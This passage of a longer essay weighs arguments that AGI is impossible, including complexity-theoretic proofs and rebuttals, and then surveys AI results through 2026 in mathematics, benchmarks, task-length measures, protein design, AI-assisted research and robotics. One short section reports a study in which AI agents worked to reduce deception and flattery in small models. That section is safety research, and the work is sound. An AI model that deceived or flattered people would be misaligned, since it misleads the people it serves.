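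The lack of a guarantee that a model will work in new conditions also doesn't show that no adequate model is possible. Isaac Newton worked out his laws of motion and gravity from observations of the Moon, the planets and falling objects. Engineers later used them to steer spacecraft to places where nobody had ever measured anything, and could do so because the same laws applied there. A learned model can likewise keep working when conditions change if it has learned a cause, but it will fail if it has learned a coincidence. Landgrebe and Smith are right that an engineer can't determine from training error alone which it has learned. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens, because no theorem about ergodicity settles the question.

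People have no guarantee of performing well in new conditions either. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) finds that an AI can count as general only relative to some mix of tasks. Even a tiny change in the mix can be enough for the AI to lose that status, because the new mix may include more of the tasks it does badly. This seems to support Landgrebe and Smith, but the paper adds that human competence depends on the mix in the same way. People do well at the tasks that their surroundings and culture prepared them for and badly at long arithmetic, which any calculator can do. Yet a process that depends entirely on past conditions can produce something that works in very different ones. Natural selection shaped the human brain in a world without writing, cities or cars, and the brain copes with all three.

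### Two theorems that do not settle it

People who think AGI is possible often cite the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved for neural networks around 1989. It concerns a network that takes a list of numbers x and computes g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b). The network multiplies the inputs by a grid of adjustable numbers A, adds the adjustable numbers b, applies a fixed curved function σ to each result, and combines the results using another adjustable grid, C. With enough units in the middle, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes, provided σ is not a polynomial. If σ were quadratic, for example, the network could only compute quadratics, however many units it had. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems to follow that some network could produce it.

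Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, the theorem shows that suitable numbers exist, but not that training will ever find them. Second, it covers only a fixed, bounded range of inputs, whereas the real world keeps producing situations outside any such range. Third, it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. Their answer about training is correct and important, because it means the theorem gives almost no support to the third premise. Their answer about stability is less convincing. The best reply to "yes, please" depends on what someone has just offered, but a function that takes the whole conversation as its input can follow the same rule every time. Chatbots work this way, computing each word from the conversation so far.

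They also reject Deutsch's principle, the conjecture that a quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. They point out that even if it is true, it only helps someone who already has the system's equations and starting state. For a brain, that means describing every particle and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this, which is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but not against an emulation that leaves out most of the detail or a system that does the same work differently.

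Their last and stranger objection to the principle is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path through a non-ergodic world and could not forecast what that world will do. But the same is true of a real engineer's brain, and a simulated engineer would only need to react to events as well as the original does.

### Whether acting well takes a complete model

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, reviewed the book at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He points out that the book moves between claiming that no known mathematics can model complex systems and claiming that no possible mathematics could. Its comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine requires the stronger claim, but most of its evidence is for the weaker one.

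A proof of the stronger claim would look like Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of models, but they say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled this out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. He also notes that the complex systems textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can ever understand them.

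The reply about future mathematics is sound but not very encouraging, because it depends on a discovery that may never come. Rapaport's other objection, that AI may not need such a complete model, is better. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be useful without it. People also hold conversations without being able to predict them. Rapaport thinks a mind has to ignore most of the world to act in it, so an incomplete model may be necessary as well as good enough. His example is a balloonist, who would gain nothing from knowing the position of every atom of gas in the balloon.

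The word "model" also has two senses in this argument. Every program is a mathematical object, and in that sense every computer runs a model, but the program need not be a model *of* the system it deals with. Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest complex systems, and say that nobody can compute its flows exactly. Yet aircraft autopilots fly through turbulence every day without predicting the gusts. An autopilot measures how far the aircraft has tilted, moves the controls to correct this, and measures again a fraction of a second later. They also warn that any approximation of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. That is a serious problem for a forecast that runs for weeks without new measurements, but much less of one for a machine that keeps checking what has happened.

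An autopilot's job is easy compared with an engineer's or a nurse's, and it works only within conditions that its designers expected. The human brain is better evidence that something can respond well to a world it cannot model. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. They are also materialists, so on their view a physical object already does what they say no machine can do.

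They could answer that the brain manages this because it is a complex system, while a computer merely runs a model. That would limit their argument to computers, and engineers might still build another kind of artificial system that is complex in the same way. The book denies this too, arguing that making anything like an organism would also require an adequate mathematical model. But knowing how to produce a system is different from having a model of it, and people often build things they cannot fully analyse. Rapaport notices that steam engines are among the book's own examples of systems that resist complete mathematical analysis. Watt patented his engine 55 years before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of what such engines could do. Evolution made brains without any mathematics, and AI companies train networks whose abilities they cannot derive from any equation.

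Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect that machines will fail to "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material" if developers keep test material out of training and constantly renew it. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.) Taken literally, this is already false, since nearly every long request a chatbot handles is a new sequence of words. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had no earlier solution to copy, and models now do well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover.

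A more charitable reading is that machines will fail in situations that are new in kind, not just in wording. Mathematics and small games have fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith could classify them as logic systems. Running a changing business for a year would be a harder test for an AI. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that models still achieve measurable results on tests designed to keep the answers out of training data, and that a flawed benchmark does not show that an ability is missing.

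If someone repaired the argument and proved that no computer program can keep responding well as conditions change, this would rule out AGI on a computer and any transformative AI that had to work unsupervised for long in the open world. It would not rule out AI that works on problems whose rules stay the same, such as proving theorems or designing molecules, while people deal with the unexpected and retrain it when necessary. Landgrebe and Smith say in a footnote that language models are very effective at software engineering if someone carefully reviews their output. According to Rapaport, their book says that the challenge ahead is "finding new occupations for those whose labour will be mechanised". Neither remark is a prediction of another Industrial Revolution, but they show that a person can consider AGI impossible and still expect AI to take over a good deal of work. AI's total effect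 would then depend on how much the remaining human work slows everything down.

### Learning to behave like a person

Landgrebe and Smith think that the right model does not exist. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists, because on their assumptions the human mind is one. They ask how long it would take to find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, whose data contain no errors or bias. She can collect as many examples as she has time for and use any learning method, including those not yet invented. If the problem is too hard for her, it should be too hard for real engineers.

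They call this problem AI-by-Learning. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. For each situation, some set B_s of behaviours counts as human-like, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often it would succeed by picking behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which it must beat that. Ingenia's method only has to work with some probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d as the situations get longer.

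This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, so that guessing works 1% of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and the required margin is 1/n², or one in a million, a program that behaves like a person 1.0001% of the time is good enough. If δ is also 1/n², Ingenia's method has to produce such a program only once in a million attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues still conclude that the problem is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

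### How the proof works

They prove this by showing that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this other problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, but this is unproved.

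Hirahara's problem, in the version that van Rooij and colleagues use, is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw examples, each of which is a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. She knows in advance that one of two things is true, and she has to find out which:

- Some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most *k* bits does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

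These possibilities can be hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. Labels that come from a short program can seem completely random to someone who doesn't know the program, just as an encrypted message looks like noise without the key. Trying every program would take too long, since there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 40,000 years.

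The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour in that situation, and set her limit K to *k*. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Let her run her method many times. Test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best.
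4. If a perfect program exists, her method will almost certainly have produced one that beats a coin toss by a detectable margin. If no good program exists, it cannot have done so.
5. The best program's score therefore reveals which possibility is true. The whole procedure is fast, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. Since it is not, Ingenia cannot have such a method.

The margins are far enough apart for the test to work. Suppose that *n* is 10,000 and Ingenia's programs must beat a coin toss by 1/n, so they must be right 50.01% of the time. A few hundred million tests are enough to distinguish this from 50%. With a typical choice of the constant in Hirahara's problem, the best program in the hopeless case beats a coin toss by only about 10⁻³⁰, which is far too small to detect by testing.

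Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception as well as to whole minds. They argue that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because fitting the pieces together would then have to be intractable.

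### Human behaviour is not just any behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. He explains that the proof needs Ingenia's method to work on whatever examples she gets from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on encrypted noise would meet Ingenia's goal, but it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof would no longer reach a contradiction.

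The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* distribution of this kind. To rule out human-like AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that no fast method can learn the *particular* distribution that describes what people do. That distribution is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, English speakers mostly follow English grammar, and the scenes people see contain edges, surfaces and objects. The proof doesn't use this structure or rule out that it makes learning easier.

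Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels such as "goldfish" and "school bus". Replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet photographs" leaves every step of the proof unchanged, so the proof implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable too. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that labelled them well. The proof would even rule out learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones, which takes little more than averaging a picture's brightness and comparing the result with a threshold. Since the same reasoning leads to these false conclusions, it cannot establish whether human behaviour is hard to learn.

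The general mistake is to treat a problem that is hard in the worst case as hard in every case. Suppose a host must choose from 100 possible guests while obeying a set of rules. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. If the rules can be of any length, this is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, one of the best-known NP-hard problems. But if each rule mentions at most two people, such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "do not invite both Bob and Cara", a computer can solve the problem almost at once. Leaving out Ann forces the host to invite Bob, which means leaving out Cara, and so on. If this chain ends in a contradiction, the host tries inviting Ann instead. If both choices fail, no list will work. Otherwise the host keeps the choice that worked and moves on to the next undecided guest, following at most 200 chains in total.

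This shortcut doesn't work for three-person rules. If the rule is "invite Ann, Bob or Cara", leaving out Ann does not determine what to do about the other two, and the host may have to try a huge number of combinations. How hard her list is to make depends on its rules, so she can't assume it will be hard just because guest lists in general are. Large problems of a hard type can sometimes be solved too. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists.

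Children provide another reason to doubt that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. A child watches and listens to other people and within a few years behaves in recognisably human ways, much more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia any method and assume that the mind is a computation, so she could use whatever method a child's brain uses. They might answer, correctly, that a child inherits much of this ability and does not learn it from examples, but the theorem does not account for that kind of help.

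Computer scientists call such a head start an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The 2012 network looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which helps because a goldfish is still a goldfish wherever it appears. No single bias suits every possible problem, but the argument needs only one that suits human abilities. The serious question about the third premise is how hard such a bias is to find. Evolution found one, perhaps with a great deal of luck. Guerzhoy admits that people may never find one, but says that nobody has proved it impossible to do so.

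### Attempts to close the gap

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy thinks this rules out too little, because a computer can also efficiently produce gibberish that no person would write.

A more promising repair relies on people's ability to follow any algorithm with pen and paper. Human behaviour then includes the results of encryption and other calculations that are practically impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that nobody has shown that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, since they mostly use known ones and have little working memory. Learning also becomes easier if the examples include the intermediate steps that people write down. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task is impossible but no longer interesting, because people can't do it without the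 key either and don't need to do it to be good at work such as chemistry.

A repair would therefore need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that some useful part of it is too hard to learn even with the best inductive bias. Such a description would be a major achievement in psychology. Guerzhoy does not say that a repair is impossible, and he has not proved that human behaviour is learnable.

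In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their proof precisely enough for others to find the flaw. He also poses a dilemma for people who believe both that the mind is physical and that no physical process can feasibly produce anything with human-level language. Evolution was a physical process that produced people, so he argues that either NP-hard problems have fast solutions after all or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the standard view of NP-hard problems than to believe in such an accident.

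Guerzhoy's dilemma is weaker than it looks. As Shulman and Bostrom explained, only the survivors of an unlikely accident are around to wonder about it, so human existence does not by itself rule the accident out. A third option follows from Guerzhoy's own earlier objection. Evolution had to solve only one case of a hard problem, and that case may have been easy.

If a repaired proof did cover human behaviour, it would show that training a system on examples of what people do could not feasibly make it behave even slightly like a person across the whole range of human situations. That would block one way of building AI, but it would not obviously rule out brain emulation, because a brain scan contains information that examples of behaviour do not. It might not rule out training by practice either, since a program that gets its feedback from a proof checker or a laboratory is not being trained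 to copy people.

The success condition in AI-by-Learning is also a poor measure of whether a machine can do valuable work. It counts a response as right only if a person might have given it. A chess program that plays better than any human fails whenever it makes a move no human would make, and so would an AI that designed a battery no engineer could design. To rule out transformative AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to replace "human-like" with "useful" and prove, for example, that no feasible method can find a program that designs much better batteries, even if engineers can build and test every design.

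## What AI systems have done up to December 2026

In mathematics it is easy to tell whether an AI's answer is right and not just human-like, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. As late as May 2025, AI helped mathematicians only in small ways. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites and tests computer programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

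By July 2026, AI was solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years. The conjecture is that every network in which no single link is the only connection between two parts has a set of loops that together cover each link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces cover each edge twice. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the proof is surprisingly short and that OpenAI's staff had to tell the model not to give up.

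### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids such as air, water and honey. Mathematicians had studied them since the nineteenth century without knowing whether the equations allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach infinite speed at some point, which they call "blowup". Real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations only approximate them, and the answer has no immediate practical use. But the question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

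People had already come close, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Most researchers looked for blowup using computer simulations. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba instead combined infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved on its own, into a flow that blows up. However, their flow needed a non-smooth outside force to stir the fluid, and the prize problem allows only smooth forces.

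OpenAI used a model it had not released to run about 10,000 AI agents on the problem. The agents sent one another almost five million messages. After 88 hours they had a proof of blowup under a smooth force, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into a form a computer could check. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars.

Credit for the proof is disputed. OpenAI announced it on 8 September 2026, twelve hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced AI-assisted solutions to several related problems, which he had found with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI admitted that rumours of their work prompted its own attempt. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from work he had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied all such allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI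 claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, said that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the two mathematicians' method, though the two had not found the last step themselves.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, blowup with no outside force. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that few people noticed because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

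### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The standard formula predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, should lie on a single line.

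In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. Such a bound can keep rising without ever reaching a proof, so Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reasonably concluded that the main problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In mid-November, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

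Alpöge's proof, which he worked on with Claude, came a few days later. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) reproduces his account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the matching setting for the Riemann hypothesis. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that current AI could not have done it alone, since an exceptional mathematician had guided it for months. That is a fair description of this proof, but it fits other results less well. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 377 open problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres,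 2026) summarises a Quanta article which reports that most of them came from a single prompt.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so a persuasive style cannot hide a gap in the argument.

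Things can still go wrong around the kernel. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about such a proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the statement in the code match the theorem that people care about?
- Does the code run without errors?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
- Could the proof be exploiting a bug in the checker?

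Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong in Lean. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove the faulty version, but other mistakes might turn a hard theorem into an easy one. A related problem affects OpenAI's October release of 722 papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. OpenAI has also withdrawn three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error.

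The last question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded by building more checkers, in the hope that no two would share a bug. Breitner also wrote one that comes with a proof of its correctness.

The Riemann proof passed all four tests within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library, Mathlib. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people ran the code successfully, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard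 axioms. The result is therefore more certain than most journal theorems, whose proofs only a few referees have read.

A check of this kind doesn't explain anything, though. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument, but it still takes its central inequality from the Lean code. People can come to understand an AI proof, however. A month earlier, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where they might lie. Human experts had worked through that argument by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

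### Why one sum is hard and its twin is easy

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent and the determinant, which are sums of the same products, except that the determinant subtracts some of them. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of a grid with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. There are six ways to choose one number from each row and column, and their products are 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105. The permanent is the sum of all six, 450. The determinant adds 45, 84 and 96 but subtracts the other three, which gives 0.

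The shortcut works because subtracting one row from another does not change the determinant. If you subtract the second row from the third, and then the first from the second, both the second and third rows become 3 3 3. A grid with two identical rows always has a determinant of 0, so no multiplication is needed. The shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because the same subtractions change it from 450 to 108.

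The new proofs show that computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in *n*, the number of rows in the grid. Nobody had been able to prove this for 47 years. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of roughly *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3), where *c* is a constant. Because the exponent keeps rising as the grid gets larger, the minimum eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, even *n*¹⁰⁰. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI's minimum is a little lower. Both are far below the 2ⁿ or so operations that the best known method takes, so the true minimum could still lie anywhere in a huge range.

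In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called this the field's most important result of the year so far. It does not settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast solution. An ordinary computer can manipulate the individual binary digits of a number, and the theorem does not rule out that this could help it compute the permanent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that P versus NP was still open on 3 December.

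### Walking around a polyhedron

In the same week, OpenAI published AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Both are about linear programming, which companies use to decide, for example, how much of each product to make when labour and materials are limited. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which dates from 1947, finds that corner by moving from corner to corner along the edges.

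The length of such a walk depends on how far apart the corners can be. Warren Hirsch suggested that in a shape with *n* faces and *d* dimensions, *n* − *d* edges are always enough. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more. Experts still disagreed about whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* was always enough. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is, so on some shapes every method that walks along the edges will be slow.

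The other result is a linear programming algorithm that is guaranteed to be fast on every problem. Earlier methods with this guarantee needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits, and the new one does not. The mathematician Stephen Smale included finding such an algorithm on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

AI's successes span many areas of mathematics. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, sees "major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics", including many on questions he had worked on or posed. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of OpenAI's October release, covers topics from quantum computing to the number of colours needed to colour the plane. It also repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

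### Games without instructions

A model that works on a famous problem has usually been trained on a lot of text about it. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test what an AI does when it has no relevant text to draw on. Each task is a small game on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and later levels add new complications.

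The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. The foundation squares this ratio, so an AI that takes ten times as many moves as a person scores 1% on that level. A low score can therefore mean that a model won but used far more moves than people did. When the test came out, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1%.

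Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, according to figures Mowshowitz published in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models; ARC Prize verified the 100% score. The connecting software accounts for the 30-point gap, so the standard score understates what the model can do with suitable support. The adapted score partly reflects the work of the engineers who built that support.

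The problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 are closer to a mathematician's work. Epoch AI, a research group, asked professional mathematicians to write problems that could take a specialist weeks, and thought that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that is hard to guess and that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem that no earlier AI had solved. OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems and answers, so its models' scores are somewhat less convincing than scores on a test it had never seen.

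### How long a task AI can finish

A proof or a game may need only one kind of thinking, whereas a programmer's project can involve hundreds of small steps, any of which might ruin it. METR measures this by the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Its researchers first time skilled people on a range of software tasks, from ones that take seconds to ones that take many hours. They then give the same tasks to an AI and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In the simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

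1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The AI succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, which METR calls its time horizon. This is the length of the task for a person. The AI itself may finish much sooner.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which would imply a little over three hours by February 2026. That month, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR had so few tasks long enough to challenge the model that the true figure could have been anywhere from 6 to 98 hours.

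An AI with a horizon of 14 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it cannot simply be left alone for 14 hours. METR found in 2025 that models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also called AI's abilities "jagged" because leading models still failed at some tasks that seem simple, such as counting the objects in a picture.

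Newer models have completed some much larger projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions one in which AI translated Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, confirmed that they were real and drafted fixes. These examples show what the best runs can achieve, but not how often AI succeeds, because people rarely publicise failed projects.

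### Designing proteins

Results in biology take longer to check, because someone has to make the molecule and test it. Many drugs are proteins that work by sticking to a particular target in the body, and it is difficult to design a new protein that will stick. Until recently, the AI systems that did this well were specialised models trained on protein structures.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could also design proteins, by reasoning about the problem and writing code. Laboratories made and tested the designs, and found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a news report in *Nature*. The GPT-6 models had help from specialised models in supplying sequences and choosing which candidates to test.

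The result is new because a model built for general use could do much of this work. Its success rate is not a record. BindCraft, a specialised design program that its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, succeeded with 10 to 100% of its designs, depending on the target, though the two sets of targets were different, so the rates are not strictly comparable. A protein that binds to its target must still be developed into a drug and shown to be safe and effective in people.

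### AI that does AI research

AI companies have been quick to use their models in their own work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect the companies' figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

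These are Anthropic's figures about its own products, and neither measures how much faster research goes. A company whose AI writes 80% of the code does not make discoveries five times as fast, because its staff still have to choose experiments, wait for results and find mistakes. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to make AI progress accelerate by itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

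In a study from August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested AI agents as researchers more directly, asking agents at Anthropic to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. The agents could try a method, measure how much the behaviour changed and then try another. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Agents do worse when there is nothing to measure. In another study that month, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two proposals for safety research was better, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a person and 50% for chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two of them scored about the same as chance and one scored worse. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI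 predicted more accurately than experts which ideas would succeed, so this weakness may depend on the kind of judgement involved. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### Robots and driverless cars

Physical work has the fewest good measurements of AI ability, and AI systems do much worse on them than on mathematics tests. Driving is the main exception. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human driving in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that seemed to have caused a serious injury. Crashes this severe are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, but they handle unpredictable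 traffic there every day.

Housework has proved harder for AI than driving. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained a simulated robot to do 50 long household chores, and the winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. The simulation also left out many difficulties of a real kitchen.

Robots do better at a job when they can practise it. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, reported in November 2025 that its robots improved by learning from their own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work they finished in an hour and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso drinks for thirteen hours. The robots had practised all of these jobs beforehand, so the results do not show how well they would do a job they had never tried.

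## What the record of progress proves and what it leaves open

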